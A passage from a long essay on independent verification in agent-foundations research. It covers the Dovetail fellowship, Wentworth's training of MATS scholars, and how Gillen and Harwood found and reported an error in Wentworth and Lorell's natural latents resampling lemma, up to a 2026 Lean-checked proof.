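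Incentives probably explain much of the shortage of detailed reviews. Researchers who find the agenda promising would rather extend it, and those who find it unpromising have little reason to spend weeks on the details. The theory also changes quickly. Chan, Lang and Jenner warned that a better framework might make some of the formal work they were recommending obsolete, and natural latents soon replaced much of what they had formalised. Soares thought the field had too few people who reduce abstract claims to minimal examples, and suggested this work as a way for newcomers to enter the field, perhaps with help from MATS.

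Demand has fallen as well. One of the 2023 review's authors later thought that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before, and that this was the main reason the review had been of limited use. He had wanted to correct some junior researchers' overly optimistic view of the agenda. He still considered the effort reasonable given what he and his co-authors knew at the time, but said he would now focus on a few key points instead of trying to cover everything.

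## The Dovetail fellowship in agent foundations

Soares had suggested that newcomers might learn to reduce abstract claims to minimal examples, perhaps with help from MATS. Wentworth had already tried to teach a similar skill at MATS. Alex Altair, an independent researcher and former MATS scholar, later started a fellowship now called Dovetail. Its fellows write explainers of existing theorems and try to prove new ones, and some of them have studied Wentworth's work together.

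### Wentworth's workshops

*MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022) describes how Wentworth used that summer's programme to test his ideas about producing strong researchers. He put his scholars in teams of three because people who are good at all three of theory, experiments and writing are very rare. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third person who wrote up the work and helped the theorist think. The third person's role in that thinking was to ask for examples and restate the theorist's idea without adding to it, because someone else's idea can easily overwrite a half-formed intuition.

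The scholars did many exercises in pairs. In one, a scholar reads the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and invents a concrete example after each sentence, while a partner complains that the example is too vague. Wentworth quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who did this when mathematicians described a theorem to him. Feynman pictured an object that met each condition and called out "False!" if the conclusion didn't hold for that object. In another exercise, one partner turns an intuition into a mathematical conjecture, then checks that whatever can vary in the example can also vary in the formula. In both exercises, scholars practise finding counterexamples, the third kind of evidence on the scale in the first section.

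In *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022), a trainee named Rohan recorded a later round day by day. The group met online four times a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. In the theory week, participants tried to define the boundary of an agent, looked for mistakes in one of the definitions, and then tried to state and prove a conjecture. Wentworth said afterwards that he had run the conjecture session badly. Many participants had turned an intuition into a definition without claiming that anything followed from it, so they had nothing to prove or refute. Participants practised Wentworth's way of working, but none of the sessions Rohan describes taught the theorems about natural abstractions, so they would still have had to learn that mathematics from the posts.

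Participants also learned which problems Wentworth thought important. In an exercise called the game tree, they listed proposals for alignment, worked out how each would fail, patched it, and looked for obstacles that kept recurring. Wentworth hoped this would bring them sooner to the problem he worked on, which is how to identify the concepts an AI system uses. He pointed out that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had reached the same problem by very different paths. That is some evidence that the problem matters, but trainees who reach it in Wentworth's own workshop add little to that evidence. In the last week, participants presented their plans to him for feedback. Rohan thought most of the value came from interesting remarks Wentworth made in passing, and that people could get the same value by reading a lot of Wentworth's posts.

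Wentworth thought he would need closer to a year to produce researchers with skills like his. Trainees would spend the extra time learning technical material and seriously trying to solve famous hard problems, such as the Collatz conjecture.

MATS had mentors choose a scholar's first research direction, but expected scholars to develop their own during the programme. Some went on to do very different work from their mentor's. Thomas Larsen, who helped with the infra-Bayesian exercises, was in Wentworth's summer 2022 cohort. According to MATS, he then studied under Soares, continued that work at MIRI, and left to found an AI safety advocacy organisation.

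It is not clear whether Wentworth trained Altair too. Dovetail's *Contributors* page describes Altair as a former MATS scholar and MIRI fellow but doesn't name his mentor. The two were in contact by 2022, when Altair thanked Wentworth, Chan and Gillen for feedback on his explainer *Introduction to abstract entropy*. Chan and Gillen both later examined Wentworth's theory.

In early 2024 Altair led a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, on what he called the agent structure problem. He credited the problem to Wentworth in his final presentation, *What structure is and why it matters*. The question is whether a system that optimises well enough must have the internal structure of an agent. A lookup table is the usual counterexample, since it can list the right action for every situation without reasoning. One possible answer is that a large table needs a much longer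 program than an agent that works out its actions.

### Fourteen applications

Altair advertised the fellowship in September 2024, in *Work with me on agent foundations* (Altair, 2024), after the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant. He offered $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months. He said his own mathematics was at the level of a second-year graduate student, and that the successful applicant might know more than he did and could even end up advising him.

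His *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) records that he received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow, evidently Alfred Harwood, joined automatically from the AI Safety Camp project. Harwood had a doctorate in physics and had taken part in the camp that January. The other three were two undergraduates and a master's student.

Altair turned some applicants down because they knew too little mathematics or had interests too far from his, and others because they were too advanced, in mathematics or in their careers, for him to help. This makes sense for a mentor with limited time and money, but applicants who don't need his help are also more likely to be able to check a proof without its author. A programme meant to produce independent verifiers might have started with those people and paid them to read.

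He noticed that the applicants fell into two groups, those who already belonged in spirit to the agent foundations and LessWrong community and those who seemed to be applying for anything related to AI. He rejected people who were clearly not interested in agent foundations for its own sake. The fellows he chose were therefore likely to be motivated, but they had probably also encountered the field's main assumptions already and found them at least plausible.

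The grant was for $60,000. By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. That is about 250 hours each, not much more than the 200 hours that Parker and Garrod each spent learning infra-Bayesianism alone. Altair spent another $3,840 on a website, graphic design, copy-editing and a set of talks. He also looked into buying proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but the cost seemed too high.

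The fellows spent most of the three months learning the background material, as had happened at AI Safety Camp. They produced four explainers, two posts with small original results, two opinion pieces and no papers. Altair thought the fellowship had gone well enough to extend it by four months.

### Why the fellows wrote explainers

Altair thinks most research is badly explained. Good researchers are not necessarily good writers, and he believes academic incentives make papers harder to understand. He also has fellows write explainers for their own benefit. A fellow who is starting a project has to read unfamiliar papers anyway, and explaining them in writing shows the fellow where their understanding stops. It also gives them practice for presenting their own results later.

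*Our Writings*, Dovetail's list of publications, includes an explainer of the Good Regulator Theorem. In a 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to the explainer, people disagree about whether the paper shows this.

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A system's state is a fair coin flip. The regulator also picks heads or tails, and a light stays off if the two match. The regulator's goal is to make the light as predictable as possible. It can keep the light off by copying the coin, and we might reasonably say that it then contains a model of the coin. Now add a button that turns the light off whatever the coin shows. A regulator that always presses the button does just as well without any information about the coin. It still counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, because they require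 only that the regulator's action be a function of the system's state, and a constant function meets that requirement.

Someone who restates this theorem carefully will notice that its conclusion is weaker than its slogan. Noticing this is close to the fourth kind of evidence, in which a reader shows that a correct theorem is about the wrong thing.

Another piece on the list proves a version of the theorem for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. It was probably one of the two small results. In the example without the button, suppose the regulator misreads the coin 10% of the time. If it copies what it sees, the light comes on 10% of the time, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it ignores the coin, the entropy is 1 bit. An outsider who knows some information theory could check calculations like these.

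Altair accepted that a good explainer takes a long time to write, arguably leaving less time for new results. He thought this had been worth it so far, but allowed that it might be a mistake and that aiming at papers might also produce more results. He attributed the shortage of results partly to the subject. In an experimental project, three months is enough to form a hypothesis, train a small model and write up what happened, even if the result is unexpected. Agent foundations has no equivalent, and he thought useful progress usually took longer. He also attributed some of the shortage to his own lack of skill, because he could think of others who had produced similar results in three months.

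He considers it a mistake that alignment researchers around LessWrong publish so little in academic venues. If the fellows had submitted papers, independent referees would have checked their work, as they did Kosoy's work on bandits.

### Four projects and one mentor

Altair let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and each of the four chose a different one. He couldn't keep up with the technical work of four people, even on projects he had suggested. The weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, so the fellows didn't follow one another's work closely either. In retrospect, he would have had them present their projects to each other after a few weeks, and he thought some would have been equally happy to share a project.

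This is in one respect the reverse of Kosoy's stream, where the mentor was the authority on the theory. A fellow whose mentor can't follow the details can't rely on the mentor's approval, so the fellow has to learn to check the work alone and may be the only person who checks it. Altair also wrote that he had not produced a result in three years of research, so he had no theorem of his own that fellows might have hesitated to criticise.

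He did want a say over which problems the money went to, and he had turned away people whose interests were too far from his own, so the fellows were choosing problems within his agenda. He tried to be clear that he might not be very skilled, but he suspected that his self-confidence sometimes led more easily influenced people to follow his suggestions anyway.

The best sign of independence was that the fellows began to arrange their own meetings to read papers and textbooks together, which Altair hadn't planned. They chose Wentworth's posts on natural latents, a paper on factored space models, and a textbook on singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistical models. Someone who reads a proof in a group has to explain each step to people who can say they don't follow it. Two readers found the error in a natural latents proof during a Dovetail project. The fellows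 also used a small online chat server to which Altair had invited outside researchers, and it became so busy that he stopped following every conversation.

### A fellow argues against natural abstractions

In late 2024 one of the fellows published *Abstractions are not Natural*, after failing to convince Altair and the others in conversation. The fellow argued that two minds use the same abstractions almost entirely because the minds are alike, and that the world has little to do with it. The argument removes one similarity at a time. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Someone who has never seen a laptop won't have a concept of one. A tarantula won't learn what Bulgaria is, even if it is exposed to history lectures.

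The last similarity is in the two minds' goals, which the fellow illustrated with an invented game. An agent moves a cursor around a 6 by 6 pixel board and can flip any pixel between black and white. Agent A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B scores for black pixels in the middle 4 by 4 square and white pixels around the rim. Both agents' programs must be short, so neither can store a separate rule for every pixel. The fellow expected A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "middle" and "rim", although the two agents have the same senses, surroundings and memory limits.

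The fellow argued that if the hypothesis requires all these things to be similar, it comes close to the claim that identical minds form identical concepts. The fellow suggested several ways to repair the hypothesis. One, proposed by Altair, was that small changes in an agent's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, so that very different abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Another was to claim only that the world contains an objective set of abstractions, and to prove separately that successful agents must use them.

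The first commenter to reply said that the hypothesis requires agents with fairly general abilities, but not similar goals. If capable agents with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations. Weak agents may each use only some of the natural abstractions, and not the same ones, but all of them should draw on the same discrete set. On this view, A's lack of the concept "middle" does not count against the hypothesis, but it would count against the hypothesis if agents each divided the board at a slightly different place, with no preferred dividing line.

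The fellow then tried to restate the position, saying that even an agent that cared only about the exact positions of particular atoms would end up using natural abstractions, because it couldn't achieve its goals without them. The commenter otherwise agreed, but said that an agent could do without them, though it might need exponentially more computation or data, for instance to simulate everything at the quantum level. The fellow thanked the commenter for the clarification.

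This answer makes the hypothesis more precise but harder to test. If two systems fail to converge, a defender can always say that at least one of them isn't capable enough yet. To rule that out, we would need a measure of general ability that doesn't depend on whether a system uses the expected concepts.

The fellow made a similar point to a second commenter, saying that people kept agreeing that many systems don't converge, then moved on to another part of the hypothesis without counting this against it. The fellow asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. The commenter answered that it would be evidence if different AI systems didn't converge in how they represent reality. But the commenter also said the hypothesis was true only under restricted assumptions, and that the question was how restricted they were.

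A third commenter changed the game so that both agents play on the same board. Agent A then has to predict B, so it will learn B's concepts too if it is capable enough.

Nobody in the discussion applied the definition of a natural latent to the game, although the calculation is short. If the starting colours are independent coin flips, one pixel gives no information about any other, so the only quantity we could recover from whichever of two separate pixels we looked at is a constant. The colours on a fresh board therefore have only a trivial natural latent, and neither agent's concepts are natural in this sense.

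Suppose an observer sees a finished board and doesn't know whether A or B played. The two agents want different colours at 18 of the 36 pixels, nine on the left half and nine on the right. The observer can therefore identify the player from either half, and once the player is known, seeing one half gives no further information about the other. The player's identity thus satisfies both conditions for a natural latent with no error. Two observers with different goals would both find it useful for prediction. This supports the third commenter, because an agent's concepts become part of the environment once the agent has acted on them. It also shows that the original game is a poor test of the formal theory, because under that theory the random colours contain no abstraction for the two agents to share.

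The fellow had therefore disputed the informal version of a premise, not the mathematics. The repairs suggested in the post are all attempts to save some form of the hypothesis, so the fellow starts by rejecting Wentworth's framing and ends up working within it. The fellow is still right that the existence of an objective set of abstractions does not prove that minds will use it. Chan and colleagues had made the same point the year before, but the fellow quoted their review, so the agreement is not fully independent.

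One commenter described the fellow's public criticism of the hypothesis as confused and "a bit overtly hostile", and the fellow apologised to anyone who had found it hostile. Another reader thought the post was not hostile, and a third found it easier to engage with because it made its arguments without hedging.

### Ten weeks at a time

In 2025 Dovetail won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Harwood was by then leading the group with Altair, less than two years after joining Altair's camp project. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* offered places to roughly four to six people for ten weeks, with some extensions to a full year. Full-time pay was equivalent to £36,000 a year. Applicants went through three interviews and wrote a project proposal, for which Dovetail paid them £200.

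The leaders were now willing to consider people with far more mathematical expertise than either of them. They asked for mathematical maturity and said that nobody was an expert in agent foundations. They would decide whether to extend a fellowship based partly on how well the person fitted the group's culture. The suggested projects included Wentworth and Lorell's open problem on deterministic natural latents, with a comment by Harwood as a possible starting point.

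The next cohort began in November 2025, and its fellows gave their talks one at a time from the end of January 2026. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026) lists five talks, including Léo Cymbalista's introduction to computational mechanics, a theory of how much a predictor must remember about a random process. Margot Stakenborg spoke about world models, and Guillermo Martin spoke about the idea that rewards can express any goal. Winter Cross gave a talk called "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured".

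Santiago Cifuentes produced the clearest new result by extending a theorem of Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They had proved that we can reconstruct an agent's environment from its choices if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Suppose an action works 30% of the time. We ask the agent to choose between two goals for 100 attempts, either at most r successes or more than r. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is 29 or lower, and "at most r" when r is 30 or higher. We can work out the probability from the point where it switches, even if we can't look inside the agent.

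The original theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random and can see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes said he had dropped both assumptions. An agent that chooses at random might sometimes choose the less likely goal, so we can no longer tell from a single choice which side of the switching point we are on. His subject was close to one of the projects in the advertisement, so a fellow could make progress on a problem the leaders had suggested. Researchers outside Dovetail had proved the original theorem, and they or anyone else who understands its proof could check the extension.

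Robert Adragna, another fellow in this cohort, returned to the question from 2024. He studied how natural abstractions could be universal and still depend on an agent's goals, and what it would take to test the hypothesis experimentally.

The 2026 round was more restricted because its funding conditions limited it to UK residents, who had to finish by mid-August, according to Dovetail's *2026 Dovetail Research Fellowship*. Extensions depended on further funding. Pay rose to £30 an hour, equivalent to £62,400 a year, and applicants no longer had an interview about their proposal. Dovetail still expected fellows to need about six weeks to understand how the concepts related to the research problems, which left four weeks for research. In his retrospective the year before, Altair had estimated that bringing a new fellow up to speed took about three months, longer than the fellowship now lasted.

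## How two readers found the error in a natural latents proof

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the clearest recorded error in this mathematics. Gillen had been Wentworth's scholar at SERI MATS in 2022, and Harwood led Dovetail with Altair. In 2025 they started a Dovetail project on Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents proofs, mainly to get practice with them. The proof they chose had come out just before they began.

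### What Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove

Suppose X1 and X2 are words drawn independently from the same dictionary, which is either French or Polish, and the two dictionaries share no words. The language is a natural latent. We can tell the language from either word, and once we know it, one word gives no further information about the other. Now suppose the latent also includes an unrelated coin flip. The new latent still meets the stochastic conditions exactly, but it fails the deterministic ones by a full bit, because nobody can work out the flip from the words. In this example, dropping the flip fixes the problem.

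When a stochastic natural latent is exact, the observables fall into separate blocks like these two dictionaries, and the label of the block is a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if an approximate stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, there is also a deterministic latent whose errors are not much larger. In spring 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. A bound of 2ε or 3ε would be enough, but it had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. They said they might pay part of the money for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything like the conjecture.

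Wentworth and Lorell wanted the theorem because deterministic latents are easier to work with. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that such a latent is approximately unique, so two people who each find one have found nearly the same variable. Stochastic latents are not unique in this way, since adding another coin flip to one gives a different latent. But they are easier to look for in data, because a researcher can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. With the theorem, a researcher could find a stochastic latent in a dataset and then rely on the results about deterministic ones. Wentworth and Lorell expected to largely abandon stochastic latents once they had the theorem, and to base nearly all their later work on it.

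### The August proof

In August 2025, after about four months of work, they published a proof with a bound of 9ε and closed the $500 bounty.

The proof first resamples the latent, keeping X1 and X2 but replacing Λ with a Λ′ drawn from P(Λ|X2). Because the draw uses only X2, Λ′ meets one of the two redundancy conditions exactly, and the rest of the proof relies on this exactness. We then take a latent for which no error can be reduced without increasing another, and show that any two of its values that can occur with the same X2 lead to the same predictions about X1. We can merge such values without increasing any error. Once no more can be merged, X2 determines the latent, as a deterministic natural latent requires.

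All of this depends on resampling not greatly increasing the errors in the other conditions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) had published the necessary lemma separately, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. By the lemma, if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the one that resampling doesn't remove is at most 9ε for Λ′. The main proof used the lemma again, with the variables in different roles, to bound the mediation error. The lemma's proof has three steps.

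1. *Scale all the errors down.* Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a fixed constant. Every error in the lemma shrinks by exactly the factor p, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the lemma fails anywhere, it also fails for errors as small as we like, and it is enough to prove it for tiny errors.
2. *Replace KL divergence with something easier.* KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so we can't bound a journey by adding up its stages. When two distributions P and Q are close, a Taylor expansion gives D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)². The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities.
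3. *Apply ordinary geometry.* The lemma's conclusion concerns two distributions that are three hops apart. Each hop has length at most √(ε/2), so the whole distance is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this and doubling it gives 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case and found errors of about 8ε, just under their bound. They thought a more careful argument would reduce the 9 to 4.

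### Why the steps do not fit together

The scaling in step 1 and the geometry in step 3 are correct, but step 1 doesn't justify the Taylor expansion in step 2. The expansion requires the difference between √P and √Q to be small relative to √P. Scaling shrinks P and Q by the same factor, so it makes the errors small in absolute terms but leaves the relative difference unchanged.

If an outcome has probability 0.1z under P and 0.2z under Q, and everything else goes to the constant, the relative difference is (√0.2z − √0.1z)/√0.1z = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however small z is. As z goes to zero, the KL divergence approaches 0.0307z (in natural units), and the approximation in step 2 gives 0.0343z. Both vanish, but the approximation stays about 12% too high. The error is much larger when P is far larger than Q, and the ratio of the true divergence to the approximation has no upper limit. This ratio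 is 2.2 when P is 100 times Q and 6.4 when P is a million times Q.

An example made up here shows what happens to the lemma. Two sensors each read high or low. Half the time both are low. The rest of the time sensor 2 is high, and sensor 1 is too, except for one time in a million when it stays low. A lamp comes on one time in a thousand when sensor 1 is high, and never when it is low. The latent is whether the lamp is on.

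Once sensor 1's reading is known, sensor 2 gives no further information about the lamp, so one redundancy error is zero. The other is tiny because sensor 2 almost always agrees with sensor 1. We then resample the lamp from sensor 2. The new lamp comes on about one time in a thousand when sensor 2 is high, even in the rare cases when sensor 1 is low. Given only that sensor 1 is low, the chance that the new lamp is on is about one in a billion. If sensor 2 is high, that chance is a million times greater. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that factor.

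The table gives the redundancy error after resampling, divided by the larger redundancy error before it. By the lemma, this ratio should never exceed 9.

| How often sensor 1 is low when sensor 2 is high | Ratio of KL divergences | Ratio of squared Hellinger distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 2.0 |

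In Hellinger distance the error at most doubles, well within what step 3 allows. In KL divergence the factor by which the error grows keeps increasing as the sensors agree more closely. The lemma assumes that every combination of values is possible. Some combinations here are impossible, but we can give them a tiny probability and change these factors as little as we like. The lamp is not a natural latent, since it doesn't explain why the sensors agree, but the lemma assumes only the two redundancy conditions.

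A commenter on Lorell's later repair explained the problem in general terms. The lemma's assumptions average the error over the original distribution, while its conclusion averages it over the resampled one. In the example, the lamp is never on while sensor 1 is low, so that case has no weight in the original average. It does occur after resampling, and it accounts for nearly all of the error.

### A counterexample that looked like a rounding error

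Gillen reported the mistake in mid-October 2025, in a comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. He explained what was wrong with step 2 and gave a counterexample, with code, in which the ratio was above 10. In another of the readers' examples, the resampled error was 3.39 times the sum of all three original errors, including the mediation error. The August post's numerical tests had suggested a factor of about 1.

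The two readers found a counterexample first, and it led them to the flaw. According to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they had spent about 20 hours working carefully through the proof and felt confident of every step. By then they wanted to improve the bound, but first they looked for numerical evidence that a tighter one was true. They searched for the worst case and found a ratio that the proof ruled out.

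Gillen was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for it in his code before he began to doubt the theorem. This was a sensible first guess, because some outcomes in these examples have extremely small probabilities. A later version in the thread uses values around 10⁻⁹⁰, and ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, rounds 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰ to 1. The two readers switched to sympy, a program that can calculate to as many digits as the user wants, and the violation was still there. They later found that sympy itself sometimes lost precision without warning, and switched to Mathematica.

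Wentworth and Lorell's own searches had turned up similar counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and they had attributed these to numerical error. Gillen and Harwood also explained theirs away at first, but then spent a day looking for the bug and repeated the calculation with more digits. In the thread, Wentworth and Lorell congratulated them for actually checking.

In August, Gillen had commented on the new lemma that the scaling step "feels like magic" and that he was rather suspicious of it, but that everything else made sense to him. The algebra of the scaling step was right, and the mistake was in one of the steps he accepted. Still, he had picked out the unusual step, which took the Taylor expansion outside the range where it works. Wentworth replied by explaining how they had thought of the technique, but didn't address whether the next step could use it.

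Few other readers seem to have checked the lemma. About a month after it appeared, the only comments on it were Gillen's question and Wentworth's answer. Readers of the main theorem mostly offered congratulations. One wrote a helpful summary for a friend but said it was based on the recap alone. Another had looked for a way around the merging in the second half of the proof, which assumed the lemma was true.

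This is poor evidence that careful reading finds errors. Two capable people, one of them trained by the author, read a short proof closely to understand it, and approved a false step. On the scale in the first section, they could certainly have restated the result correctly at that point. They found the error only when they did something that didn't depend on following the argument.

### The authors' response

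One author replied that he would spend the day on the problem and post updates. He began by checking whether the counterexample was real. He also objected to the readers' explanation. Gillen had pointed to a term in the Taylor expansion that stayed constant under scaling, but the whole expansion is multiplied by P, which goes to zero, so the term vanishes. The flaw was therefore "not obviously" fatal.

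The objection was right that the term vanishes, but everything it is compared with vanishes at the same rate, so the approximation in the example above stays 12% too high. By the next update the authors had run the code and agreed that the expansion works only when Q/P is close to 1, and the scaling doesn't bring it close to 1. The counterexample was more useful than the explanation because the authors could run the code and see the bound fail, whereas an argument about a Taylor term might have gone on for days.

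With Lorell's help, the readers then strengthened their examples. The authors took a limit in which the rarest outcomes become ever rarer, and found that raising one remaining parameter could make the ratio as large as they liked. So no fixed multiple of the old redundancy errors bounds the new error, and replacing the 9 with a larger constant could not fix the lemma. By then the authors thought there was a more than 80% chance that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw.

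The authors considered measuring errors only on predictions about the observables, which would leave the latent out of the comparison. A reader pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial. Each condition compares the true distribution with one that has the same observables but a different rule for the latent, so ignoring the latent makes the two identical. The authors agreed that this form didn't work. Another comment raised the worry that a latent could mediate well on average but badly for particular values, which would matter to an agent that had learned the value.

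The two readers were also less pessimistic than the authors. They liked the existing error measure, and had spent much of a week looking for a counterexample to the main theorem and found none. In their tests, they always found a deterministic latent within about a factor of 2 of the stochastic one. They expected that somebody could still prove the theorem another way.

The authors next made a conjecture about applying two conditions in sequence, first forcing the distribution to satisfy one and then the other. Lorell refuted the most general form numerically. After an evening's exchange with a language model, the authors proved the case they most needed, for the two redundancy conditions. In that case, the error from forcing both is at most the sum of the errors from forcing each alone. This bound does hold for the lamp, where the two sides are almost equal. Unlike the lemma, it always averages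 over the original distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that the resampled lamp is itself a good latent.

The public record of the correction is good, with one gap. The theorem's post now opens with a note that a step was invalid and that the authors couldn't repair it, and the bounty's closing notice now includes "Nope, nevermind". But a copy of the lemma's post on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, has no notice above the text, so readers there learn that the lemma is false only if they reach the comments.

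The error does not affect the translation theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's paper *Natural Latents*. The argument for the theorem, given in the first section, never resamples a latent and doesn't need to turn a stochastic latent into a deterministic one. But the error removed a reason to think the theorem applies widely. The theorem covers only latents that are nearly determined by each observable, and Wentworth and Lorell no longer had a proof that the stochastic latents people might find in data could be exchanged for such latents.

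### The Jensen-Shannon repair

About two weeks after the error report, Lorell (2025) published a replacement for the lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Lorell opens by saying that, "fortunately", Gillen and Harwood had shown the authors were wrong.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q is the mean of their KL divergences from the average of the two. Equivalently, suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between P and Q, then draws a sample from the chosen one. The divergence is the amount of information the sample gives about the coin flip. The flip contains only one bit, so the divergence can never exceed one bit, however rare some outcomes are.

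Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so Lorell could add up the hops directly, as in step 3, without the scaling or the Taylor expansion. If ε1 and ε2 are the two redundancy errors and the new latent comes from P(Λ|X1), its remaining redundancy error is at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)². The mediation error has a similar bound, and neither error exceeds five times the sum of the three original errors. Resampling the lamp from sensor 2 doubles its error by this measure, which is within the bound of four times the original error.

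Lorell wasn't sure the new measure was the right one. The August theorem was about KL divergence, and a result about a different quantity didn't restore it. A commenter argued that KL divergence is meant to measure how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong measure. Another thought this loss was exactly what mattered here, since natural abstractions are supposed to be the ones that minds converge on because they predict and compress well. Lorell wanted a principled reason for choosing an error measure, beyond the fact that the proof worked with one of them.

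This time Lorell checked the bounds numerically from the start, testing them on three binary variables with random distributions and a search for violations, and later attached the code. One commenter asked a language model to write a search for counterexamples, which found none, though the commenter didn't read the code. As a control, the commenter then had the model test the August lemma in two separate conversations, and both times it reported counterexamples. Nobody in the thread verified them, but little besides the lemma itself could have influenced the second conversation. If the counterexamples were valid, a few minutes of automated searching in August might have saved the authors two months.

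### The case of binary observables

Gillen and Harwood kept working part-time on the original conjecture. They began with deterministic latents that anyone can write down for any pair of observables X and Y. Harwood worked out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* how good these latents are.

One option is a constant latent. It meets both redundancy conditions perfectly, and its only error is in mediation, where the error equals the mutual information I(X;Y). The other option is to copy one of the observables. A copy of Y mediates perfectly and can be recovered from Y, so its only error is H(Y|X), from recovering it from X. Copying X instead gives an error of H(X|Y). A deterministic latent therefore always exists with an error no greater than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X).

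Suppose X and Y are two fair coins that sometimes disagree. If they disagree 5% of the time, copying one leaves an error of 0.29 bits and the constant leaves 0.71, so copying is better. If they disagree 20% of the time, copying leaves 0.72 bits and the constant leaves 0.28, so the constant is better. The two are equal at about 11%, where each leaves half a bit, the largest error the better option can leave for two fair coins.

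The two readers then used a computer to find the best stochastic latent for such pairs. The best deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times as large. For fair coins, they nearly proved this. They showed that no small change improves their stochastic latent, but they didn't rule out a better one that differs more. Long searches over observables with three values each gave a ratio of about 1.79, and uneven coins didn't produce anything worse.

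These ratios compare the sums of the three errors, whereas the bounty compares the largest errors, and the two methods can give very different results. A commenter on the bounty had constructed a pair of binary observables for which the largest error of the obvious deterministic latents was more than five times that of the stochastic latent. Another commenter reduced this ratio to about 2.5 with a latent that is 1 only when both observables are. If we add up the errors instead, copying an observable gives about 1.7 times the stochastic latent's total error in that example, which fits the readers' figure.

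For a general proof, they hoped to show that a stochastic latent's total error can't be less than some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). A commenter on Gillen and Harwood's account refuted this with a short example. Let X and Y be strings of 20 random bits that share their first 10 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, so the error is zero, yet all three quantities are 10 bits. One of the two thanked the commenter for pointing it out. The example doesn't disprove the conjecture itself, but for larger observables the proof would have to consider latents that copy only part of X or Y.

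They stopped without a proof. They called the problem tantalisingly simple and suggested it as a test for automated theorem provers, which they thought might solve it within a year or two. The machine-checked proof came within that time, in August 2026.

### How independent they were

Wentworth had trained Gillen, and the training included practice in finding counterexamples. But Gillen says he found this counterexample while looking for a better bound. There is no sign that Wentworth trained Harwood, but the two had discussed the conjecture in the comments on the bounty post, where Wentworth tagged Harwood when sharing a technique that might help.

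Neither reader relied on Wentworth's judgement for the result. The authors had published the lemma, believed it, and dismissed the evidence against it. The readers concluded that it was false, worked out why, and gave the authors something they could run. They were also right about the main theorem, at a time when the authors feared it was wrong too. This makes them independent verifiers of this mathematics by the definition in the first section.

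Their funding probably helped. ARIA, Dovetail's funder, paid for Harwood's share of the work, so his time on the project didn't depend on whether the authors liked what he found. The authors also made it easy to disagree with them. They replied in the thread, published their own doubts as they went, and named the two readers in the opening lines of the repair. A trainee who expected a less welcoming response might have kept looking for the bug in the code instead of questioning the proof.

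The subject also made checking easier, because the lemma is about three variables and a computer can search through all the small cases. A similar search would not find a gap in most regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners, because those bounds are claims about the long run and involve infinite sets of distributions.

But Gillen and Harwood were not checking the premises. They wanted the conjecture to be true, tried for weeks to prove it, and preferred to keep the definitions as they were. They were working on a proof about existing definitions, so they had no reason to ask whether natural latents capture the concepts that people or AI systems use, and the case is not evidence either way. Other commenters, including some who admitted they hadn't studied the theorem, asked whether KL divergence was the right thing to measure.

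## The machine-checked proof of 2026 and what readers are still needed for

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the theorem that he and Wentworth had claimed a year earlier and then had to withdraw. He had spent about a month testing ways to get language models to write proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. He had not gone through the resulting proof carefully and declined to write it out in ordinary mathematical prose.

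### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user states a theorem in formal notation. The user or a language model then writes the proof, usually with tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps. This produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic logic. A small program called the kernel checks the term and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. Lean's designers limited the kernel to this job so that a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. The kernel should also reject invalid proofs written by a language model.

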